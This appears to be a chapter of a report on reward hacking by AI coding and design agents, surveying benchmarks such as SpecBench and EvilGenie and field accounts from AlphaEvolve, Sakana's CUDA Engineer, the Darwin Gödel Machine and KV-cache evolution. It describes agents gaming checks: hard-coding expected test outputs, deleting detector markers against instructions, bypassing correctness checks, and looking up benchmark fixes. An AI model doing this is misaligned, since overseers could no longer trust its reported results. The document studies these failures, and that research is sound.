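*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to large programs. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops a research agent called AIDE. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads the data format JSON, to about 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system.

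The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference solution passes every test, so a fully correct program would have no gap. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

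Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Suppose an agent's database passes all 20 visible tests and 26 of 40 hidden ones. The gap between its pass rates is 100% − 65%, or 35 percentage points. A worse database that passes 12 visible tests and 24 hidden ones has a gap of zero, because it passes 60% of each. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates performance on the hidden tests, so a small gap doesn't mean the program is good.

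In about 2,000 runs with several models, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores were in large programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

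The trend is too weak to predict the gap for a particular project, because size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into independent parts.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Weak and strong models had almost the same visible scores, so a team that switched to a cheaper, weaker model would see little change in those scores while the program got worse.

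Changing the search procedure didn't remove the gap either. One procedure refined a single program step by step, a second did the same but kept the highest-scoring version so far, and a third, AIDE, branched out from the most promising version. Anthropic's agent Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. OpenAI's agent Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with it.

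Running the search for more steps did not reliably remove the gap. Longer search sometimes improved the programs, but at other times it raised only their visible scores. The typical gap never fell to zero, and the largest gaps often grew during the search, although the typical gap stayed fairly flat in the procedure that kept the highest scorer.

Selecting programs by their visible test score can discard the better one, as happened in one run. Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. This new version recognised each test program and returned the stored output. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible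 tests and none of the hidden ones.

A team that controls only the objective could respond by writing better tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, in some runs making them about as difficult as the hidden tests. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points, and several other tasks barely changed. The database result is less precise than it looks because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help an agent that can combine the features but had no reason to, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

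### Gains that did not carry over

The same team had already compared visible and real gains in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They tested three leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) and gave each run 100 steps.

One set of tasks came from KernelBench, where agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run a neural network's individual operations on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran alone, and the hidden evaluation measured how fast a complete model trained with that kernel. The other set came from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a few instances of a problem, and the hidden score covered the full set of instances.

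The team counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were reward hacking.

Some of the kernels involved cheating, or could have. The full paper, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix to *SpecBench*, gives examples such as switching off the calculations that a network needs to learn. But the definition of reward hacking also covers honest work with a small effect. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time and a new kernel halves it. Training then takes 1% less time. Ordinary variation between measurements could hide that improvement, in which case the kernel would count as reward hacking.

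The paper also reports that the problem grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Its abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. That difference can grow even if the agents don't become more likely to cheat. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 tasks, assuming that every real gain is also visible.

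| | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a visible gain | 40 | 90 |
| Tasks with a real gain | 14 | 32 |
| Difference | 26 | 58 |
| Share of visible gains that are real | 35% | 36% |

In this case, the longer search produces more false gains and also more than twice as many real ones. A visible gain is as likely to be real after 100 steps as after 10. The measured rise fits this explanation as well as it fits the team's preferred one, that early steps find most of the real improvements and later steps find exploits.

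The team also tried self-critique, keeping the objective the same. At certain points, the system gave the model its recent changes and scores and prompted it to assess whether it was exploiting the test. If the output flagged exploitation, the system included the warning in later prompts. The table gives the share of optimisations that counted as reward hacking.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
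|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. Nothing in the method explains why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so a team could not choose a setting in advance for a new kind of task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on data-analysis tasks by asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they recorded it. The agents reward hacked in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it.

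### Selecting agents by a hidden grade

In the studies so far, the hidden tests only checked the finished work. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, also from Weco AI, used hidden tests to decide which designs survived. The designs were themselves coding agents. Their system, AIDE², has two loops, one inside the other:

1. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, for example to change how it searches or what it remembers. The language model inside stays the same.
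2. The inner agent works on a set of programming tasks with a fixed budget for each. It sees only the visible scores.
3. The inner agent submits one solution per task. The system scores these solutions on hidden data, and the average is the inner agent's grade.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent rewrites next.

Suppose the current agent averages 0.80 on the visible scores and 0.70 on the hidden ones, and a rewritten agent averages 0.90 and 0.65. Selection by visible score would keep the rewritten agent, but AIDE² rejects it because its hidden average is lower. A rewrite that only makes the inner agent better at exploiting visible tests cannot raise its grade, and may lower it by using budget that could have gone into solving the task.

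In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which had not been used to select the rewrites. The starting agent reward hacked in 55% of cases, a mid-run agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. AIDE's production version, which people had developed over two years, reward hacked in 39% of cases, the same rate as the mid-run agent.

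These percentages come from only 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, so they correspond to about 21 cases at the start, 15 for the human-built agent and 12 for the final agent. The final agent's lead of about three cases over the human-built one is too small to show that it is better. The fall from 21 to 12 is stronger evidence of improvement. Noqta, a technology website, gives slightly different figures for the run (63% at the start, 42% for the human-built agent and 34% at the end), but they are in the same order.

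The 55% is not comparable with the 73.8% from the workshop paper. Srikanth and colleagues gave each agent 20 steps instead of 100, and counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster when tested alone but in training crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

There is some direct evidence that the hidden grade changed which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, and a system that selected by visible score would have preferred them. But Srikanth and colleagues report no comparison run that selected by visible score, so the experiment cannot show that the hidden grade caused the fall in reward hacking.

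Some of the accepted changes could have reduced the reward hacking more directly. In the final agent, every request for code includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that general solutions are better. Another addition penalises solutions whose scores are far from those of the other top solutions, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that this rule had never changed which solution was chosen. They don't claim to know which of the rewrites reduced the reward hacking.

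The grade was hidden from the inner agent, but the outer agent read the grades of all earlier versions, so the grade was an ordinary objective for the outer loop. With enough rewrites, that loop could start to overfit the hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on four benchmarks they had not used for selection, and the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four.

The designs could influence their own grading to some extent. On one task, a fault in the hidden scoring script made every test case fail whenever one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but a rewrite that can fix its own grading might also be able to corrupt it.

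AIDE² is still the most favourable result here for controlling the objective. People chose what the grade measured, hid it from the inner agent and fixed the budgets, but did not restrict how the outer agent could redesign the inner one.

### What the gap measures

All three Weco studies treat a gain that fails on hidden tests as reward hacking, but most of the failures in *SpecBench* looked more like unfinished work than cheating. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately cheating, but their formula still gives this database a gap of 65 points.

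Hidden tests that combine features are also harder for an honest program to pass. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program then passes a visible test that uses one feature 95% of the time and a hidden test that uses four features 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time, a gap of 14 points. If the hidden tests use ten features each, the gap is 35 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so some of the gap's growth with program size may have nothing to do with exploitation.

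A compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision also scored lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. During development, it had passed every test in a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. On *SpecBench*, which played no part in its development, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It translated valid programs almost perfectly, but it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The earlier tests had contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues call the 14.5-point gap reward hacking, though it would be more natural to say that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs.

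The disagreement about ALE-Bench is mostly over terminology. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) scored the winning programs from four evolutionary coding systems on hidden contest tests. Two of the systems did worse on the hidden tests in at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, despite their visible gains. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen. Pelleriti and colleagues call this overfitting, or fitting a solution too closely to the examples at hand. The workshop paper describes the same thing on the same benchmark but calls it reward hacking.

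Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked directly how well hidden tests detect cheating. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid up to ten of the tests for each. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues reviewed these by hand:

| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
|---|---|
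| Reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers into the program | 7 |
| A shortcut that works for many inputs but not in general | 3 |
| A correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

Five of the seven reward hacks came from nine ambiguous problems whose tests rejected some answers that the problem statement allowed. An agent could hardly pass some of those tests without copying the expected answers. On the other 145 problems, only two of the nine solutions with a gap were reward hacks.

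Hidden tests can also miss bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test because the tests did not cover enough cases. Some agents copied answers into their programs and still failed the visible tests, so their cheating produced no gap between visible and hidden test scores. A language model that read the code detected cheating better than the hidden tests did on these short programs, but Gabor and colleagues expect it to have more trouble with large ones.

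Prasad and colleagues planted the exploits themselves. In one of their tasks, an agent predicts a number for readings from various sources, such as devices. Each device adds its own fixed amount to the number, which can't be worked out from the other data. The same devices appear in the training data and the visible test, so an agent can get a very good visible score by looking up each device's past average. If it instead ignores the device and learns the genuine pattern, its visible score is lower. The lookup is useless on the hidden test, which contains only new devices.

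Two language models read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had reward hacked. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop in score on the hidden data was 25 percentage points in the runs they judged to be reward hacking and 0.5 points in the others. But about 70% of the honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden data, so treating every drop as cheating would wrongly flag most of them. The size of the drop was much more informative, but the judges had seen the hidden scores, so their verdicts were not independent of it.

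A large gap is a problem for a team that needs a working compiler, whatever the cause, but the team can't tell from the gap alone how to fix it. Unfinished work calls for a more capable model or tests that cover the missing behaviour, while an agent that copies answers may need to lose access to them.

### Longer searches and stronger models

A longer search can make reward hacking worse for a given model, even if better models do less of it on the same task and budget. If exploits are rare, a strong model that produces them a tenth as often per try as a weak one is still more likely to produce at least one when it gets a hundred times as many tries.

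Harder tasks, like longer searches, can increase reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in game-playing environments with hidden ways to cheat and found that most cheated more as the tasks got harder. Prasad and colleagues found reward hacking in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data and 47.9% of runs with 100,000, probably because the honest pattern is easier to learn from more data. Their task with the repeated devices was an exception, because the lookup remained the easiest way to score highly however much data the agent had.

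Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but they tested the models on the same problems. They could not rule out that the newer models would still reward hack on harder problems. People tend to give better models harder work, so the rate of reward hacking in practice may not fall.

Whether better models reward hack less also depends on the kind of failure. In *SpecBench*, where most gaps came from unfinished work, a more capable model finished more of the program. But finding a planted or accidental shortcut also takes skill, so more capable models can do it more often. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the stronger models that Prasad and colleagues tested, had the highest rate, 76.1%, against an average of 57.1%.

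SWE-bench Pro tests coding agents on real software bugs that people have since fixed, so an agent with internet access or the project's full history can look up the fix. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, looked up the fix in 63% of the cases it solved. When Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase in lost points from older to newer versions.

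On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor found that score losses varied with both the model and its effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Opus 4.6 lost only 0.3 points even at its highest setting. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lost more at their highest effort settings than at lower ones, but effort doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 lost so little.

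## Accounts of AI design systems in use

The studies of coding agents measured reward hacking on tasks that researchers set up to test for it. People who run design systems for their own work have also published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts show that a failure happens in real use, and many describe how someone noticed it. Like the stories from evolutionary computation, they can't show how often it happens, and hacks that nobody notices go unreported. Most come from the people who built the system.

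### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a web interface for AlphaEvolve and studied how 11 mathematicians used it. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were fluent in Python. Each participant had a 45-minute introduction and could then run experiments on any problem for three months. They shared a chat channel with the system's designers and with mathematicians from its development team. The researchers interviewed the participants after three to four weeks, and two of the researchers sorted the interviews and chat messages by theme.

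The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 200 each. The study does not include a count of how often they rewrote their objectives, and the number of experiments can't be used to infer it because they covered many different problems. But participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. A typical participant, working on a question about matrices, began with a series of short experiments, changed the setup between them, and then let one run for several days. Another deliberately spent little time on the first description because it seemed easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it.

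Bäuerle and colleagues argue that people using a system like AlphaEvolve usually can't state their objective fully in advance and work it out by running experiments. They call this process "intentmaking". Users learn about both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve responds to different scores.

One participant wanted to cut every edge in a problem with as few hyperplanes (planes in higher dimensions) as possible. The search stalled because the score did not reflect progress toward a solution with fewer planes. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit for designs that cut most of the edges. The participant pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all, so the team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

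The table uses invented numbers to show why the size of the penalty matters. The score starts at zero and drops by one for each plane and by the penalty for each missed edge, so higher is better.

| Design | Penalty of 0.1 per edge | Penalty of 1 per edge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 planes, no edges missed | −6.0 | −6 |
| 5 planes, 2 edges missed | −5.2 | −7 |
| 5 planes, 8 edges missed | −5.8 | −13 |

With the small penalty, both incomplete designs score better than the complete one. With the large penalty, the complete design scores best, and a design missing two edges still scores better than one missing eight. The participant's goal was exact and did not change, but they still had to find out which score would lead the search towards it. Ecoffet and colleagues described such guesswork as a feature of open-ended search, but it can also arise when the target is clear.

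### Why an automatic review missed reward hacks

Before each experiment, a language model reviewed the setup for ways of cheating that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen. Participants could also run the starting program in a sandbox and inspect its output. The review caught common loopholes, but reward hacks still often appeared during the search. One program defined its own list type and changed how its length was computed, so an evaluator that checked the length would presumably have received whatever number the program supplied.

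The review examined the setup before the search had written any programs, so it came too early to catch this kind of trick. It could recognise a loophole that resembled a known one, but the search then had days to produce code that nobody had imagined when listing the known tricks. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well their tools work, and they did not compare experiments with and without the review.

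Participants mostly judged progress from the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects, rather than by reading the code. Some let a search continue after a good result to see whether a simpler solution would emerge or whether the first had just been lucky.

The participants also had less direct control over the objective than the usual division of labour suggests. A language model drafted the evaluation code from their descriptions. This let mathematicians who couldn't program use the system, but they had to correct drafts without being able to check every line. One participant reported that a request to change a single function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Others built up dozens of slightly different experiments and struggled to remember how they differed.

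This worked well enough for participants to publish several papers with new mathematical results, but the conditions were favourable. Computers could check many of the results automatically, participants had no strict limits on computing time, and a bad experiment harmed nobody. Searching for mathematical objects also has little effect on the world, so participants met Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that people must be able to react in time.

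### Evolving probes for Gemini

Another Google DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve to improve a safety tool called a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to build probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs far less to run than a second language model that reads every prompt.

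The team gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe as its starting program and let it try about 2,500 designs. The objective combined two kinds of error, false alarms and missed attacks, over several sets of prompts. The team estimated that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. The table compares the starting probe with two designs from the search and with the probe the team designed itself and chose for further experiments.

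| Error rate on test data | Starting probe | Early AlphaEvolve design | Final AlphaEvolve design | Team's own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

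AlphaEvolve's designs did worse than the starting probe on jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get past a model's safeguards) and gave more false alarms on long prompts. The objective included neither measure. This fits the theory that a search may improve its objective at the expense of whatever the objective omits. It isn't proof, because some of the team's own designs also gave more false alarms on long prompts, and the results vary between training runs. Overall, the final AlphaEvolve design was still clearly better than the starting probe and about as good as the team's own.

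The search also favored lucky probes. Training starts from random numbers, so two copies of the same probe can end up with different error rates. Suppose a search tries 2,500 equally good probes, and their measured error rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best-looking probe will appear about 0.7 points better than average. Training each probe four times and averaging the results would halve this false gain.

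Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their search was due to luck. Performance on held-out test data rose less than the search's own scores had suggested. Checking the programs for suspicious code would not have revealed this gap, because none of them contained a cheat. The team reduced the problem by training each candidate several times.

The generator influenced the designs in ways the objective did not specify. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The team suspects the cause was one of its own prompts, in which it asked the language model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

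The team recommends starting with a small search, comparing its results on measures the search is not optimising, and finding out why those measures lag before running a larger search. Much of the work went into building and correcting the evaluator.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves GPU kernels written in Nvidia's CUDA framework. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outside programmers soon tried the published kernels and found that one with a very large claimed speed-up was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results.

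The company's researchers later examined the problem in more detail in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the collection of GPU tasks that the Weco AI studies also used. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

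Many of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already identified about 40 problematic tasks among KernelBench's 250. In some, the correct output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation and still give an acceptable answer. In others, the outputs were so small that a wrong answer fell within the permitted rounding error. The original code for some tasks was also needlessly slow, which made legitimate improvements look larger than they were.

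A few fake results can dominate an average. If 196 kernels run 1.2 times as fast as the original and four appear to run 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is about 3.2 times. The median, or middle value, is still 1.2.

A kernel that does not exploit flaws in its test may still be fast only under that test's conditions. Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for one input size and then timed them on others. For two simple operations, the speed advantage shrank at the other sizes. For a larger block of an image-recognition network, the kernels stayed fast. Each search used only one size, so the team could not have predicted from its score which kernels would stay fast at others.

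The original method performed modestly in an independent test. In *EvoEngineer*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the AI CUDA Engineer from its published description and gave it 45 attempts at each of 91 operations. Its median speed-up was 1.14, 1.19 or 1.31 times, depending on which of three language models it used. Between 54% and 59% of its attempts compiled and gave correct results on five test cases.

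These figures are not directly comparable with Sakana's claims, because Guo and colleagues measured improvement over a starting CUDA kernel instead of over PyTorch. They also counted every failure to improve as a speed-up of 1, so their medians could never show a slowdown, and they were comparing the method with their own competing system. Still, their results are much closer to Sakana's corrected average than to its original claims.

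People discovered the flaw because Sakana had published the kernels and anyone with a suitable graphics card could time them. Outsiders would have found it much harder to check a design the company had kept private.

### A perfect score from the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system starts with one simple agent and an archive. At each step, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The agent reads records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its code, but the language model inside it does not change. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

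In the main experiment, selecting agents by score worked as the team intended. Over 80 steps, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The improvement carried over to tests not used in the search. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the best agent from this run solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. It also still outperformed the starting agent when the team replaced the language model.

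A second experiment had a different objective. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented the language model from falsely claiming to have used tools, which it sometimes did when its input became very long. For example, it wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all of them had passed, although it had run nothing.

To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had each agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log contained no imitated calls, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the language model.

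After 150 steps, the two best agents had average scores of 2.0, a perfect score, and 1.67. The agent that scored 1.67 had made real improvements, such as deleting made-up tool calls from the text. The agent that scored 2.0 had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore reported no made-up calls, although the language model could still produce them as before.

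The cheating agent needed only two rounds of changes. A team that chose by score alone would have picked it over the agent that had partly solved the problem.

During the search, the system hid the code that checked for made-up calls from the agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents cheated more often when they could see this code, but give no rates, so we can't tell how much hiding it helped. Hiding the code did not prevent the perfect score, because the check depended on markers that the agents' code produced. Keeping the marker-writing code where the agents could not edit it would have blocked this trick.

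### Memory compression that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a long text, it stores information about every token (a word or part of a word) in a *key-value cache*, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each word it writes. For long texts, the cache can need more memory than the model itself. One way to shrink it is to discard the information about tokens that seem unimportant.

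In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that decide which tokens to keep in a language model's KV cache. Each program has one function that scores the tokens and another that selects the best ones, up to a fixed memory budget. The evaluator applies the program to a language model and measures the model's score on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding facts in a long text. Without compression, the model scores 95.7 out of 100.

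Two 500-step searches each produced a winning program that scored 95.6 at a setting where it should have discarded 88% of the tokens. The researchers were suspicious because such heavy compression appeared to have almost no effect on the score. They checked which tokens the programs had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

A small example shows how this happened. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the budget is three. The selection function rearranges the ten positions so that the best three come last:

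1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 3, 7, 9

The original function takes the last three positions in the reordered list, 3, 7 and 9. The language model that proposed edits had deleted the code for this step, so the function returned all ten positions in their new order, and the evaluator treated them all as tokens to keep.

Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and made the evaluator check that the number of tokens kept matched the budget. The two programs then scored 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing method designed by people, scores 69.2 at the same setting.

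Fixing this failure required a better evaluator. The search was allowed to edit the selection function, so the programs had broken no rule about which code to change. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not check whether programs stayed within the budget. Counting the tokens each program keeps detects any that exceed the budget, however their code is written.

### Code marked as off limits

In a longer search of 1,500 steps, the researchers used comments in the file to narrow what the language model was supposed to edit. The comments marked the scoring code as open to changes and left out the selection function. After 1,073 steps, the best program was honest and scored about 90.7 while discarding 83% of the tokens. The researchers' own best policy scored 91.2 at the same setting.

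By step 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it. The new program's selection function had lost the same piece of code as in the two shorter searches, and the program again kept every token. This time the change was outside the marked area.

The comments did not restrict the search. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them, and the software that applied the language model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. On another branch of the same search, an edit reduced a data structure outside the marked area from 22 fields to five.

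This failure called for an enforced limit on edits. Poudel and colleagues propose about ten lines of code that would reject any change outside the marked area, and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule. The table compares what each repair would prevent if it worked as intended.

| Change | Check on the number of tokens | Enforced limit on edits |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted edit that keeps every token (shorter searches) | Stops it | Does not stop it |
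| Forbidden edit that keeps every token (longer search) | Stops it | Stops it |
| Forbidden edit to the data structure (longer search) | Does not stop it directly | Stops it |

According to the first column, the repair from the shorter searches should also have stopped the program that won the longer one. Poudel and colleagues give conflicting accounts of why it did not. In one appendix, they list the longer search among those whose rules required the number of tokens to match the budget. In another, they attribute the failures in both the shorter and longer searches to an output rule that the evaluator did not enforce.

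An evaluator that counted tokens would have rejected a program that kept all of them, whichever part of the code had changed, so the check was probably not working during the longer search. The researchers may have run that search before the repair, since they call it "earlier" in one place and "older" in another. Or the requirement may have been written down but not enforced, like the comments that marked the editable area. In either case, the second failure is not evidence against a check that runs on every candidate.

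Such a check can be hard to write because a good policy may not keep exactly the number of tokens the budget allows. The team's own best policy keeps or discards whole blocks of 20 tokens. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a budget of 12%, the exact limit is 491 tokens, but the policy keeps 24 blocks, or 480 tokens. A check for exactly 491 would reject it. For policies of this kind, Poudel and colleagues therefore require only that the positions are valid and distinct, and that the program keeps the same number of tokens from each text in a batch. The selection code sets that number. A program that could rewrite this code might keep every token and still meet these conditions, so the evaluator's check would depend on the limit on edits. An upper limit on the number of tokens kept would remove this dependence.

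The researchers noticed all of these hacks because they knew the highest plausible score. For example, a compressed cache that discards most of the tokens should not do as well as a complete one. For many design problems, nobody knows the highest plausible score. If researchers don't know how fast a kernel could be, they may mistake an impossible result for a breakthrough.

People also shaped the honest policy much more than its origin in an evolutionary search suggests. Early versions of the search tested programs on discarding only 12% of the tokens. The fourth version did well at that setting but fell about 40 points behind existing methods when it had to discard 83%. The team then switched the test to the harder setting, gave the programs new measurements, and wrote a new starting program based on earlier research. That program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only about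 0.2 points. Four 500-step searches from the old starting program never used any of the three measurements in the team's best policy, although all three were available.

That policy also had a weakness outside its objective. On LongBench-v2, which tests understanding of long documents, it answered 18.7% of the questions correctly, while an existing method that did much worse on RULER answered 26.4%. The policy got none right on the longest documents. It favours recent text, which suits RULER's tasks better than questions that depend on the beginning of a document.

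### Harm during the search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that would get past a model's safeguards, so they could test their probes. Their evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, so some candidates produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers running the model. The team changed the score to count a missing reply as a failure.

This removed the reward for crashing a server but could not prevent the first crash. A limit on prompt length would have blocked these candidates before they reached the server.

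To limit possible damage, Zhang and colleagues ran their self-modifying agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored changes to the code and recorded each agent's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour. Their agents worked on programming benchmarks and had limited network access, so this result is weak evidence of how agents with wider access would behave.

OpenAI reported that, in July 2026, models it was evaluating accessed outside systems to get answers. Preventing this requires limiting what a candidate can access during its test.

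## Mathematics, where results can be checked exactly

In most of the accounts so far, a flaw in the evaluator let a bad design score well. In mathematics, people can often write an evaluator that accepts only correct results, so a result that passes is correct however the system found it. AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems with evaluators of this kind, which makes mathematics the best evidence that controlling the evaluator can be enough.

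### Checking a construction directly

Many problems call for an object with certain properties, which a short program can check directly. An example is the earlier problem of linking 50 points without closed loops of three or four links. The program goes through all 1,225 pairs of points. A pair fails if the two points are linked and share a neighbour, which makes a loop of three, or if they share two neighbours, which makes a loop of four. If no pair fails, the network is valid, however it was produced.

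The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best possible network, has 175 links, and a laptop can quickly check that it follows the rules. But a construction shows only that a result is achievable, so showing that 176 links are impossible takes a separate proof.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, most of which they could turn into a search for a construction with a good score. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also reports the cases where it fell short. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

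In one problem, the candidates are functions f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 that are never negative. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)².

Nobody knows the lowest possible value, but every function gives an upper bound on it.

| Function | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2 |
| 1/√(2x + 1/2), which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best | 1.5708 |
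| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |

AlphaEvolve beat the previous figure. Running a small language model many times was the cheapest way to do this, at a total of a few dollars. The small model needed about twice as many attempts as a stronger one, but its bounds were just as valid.
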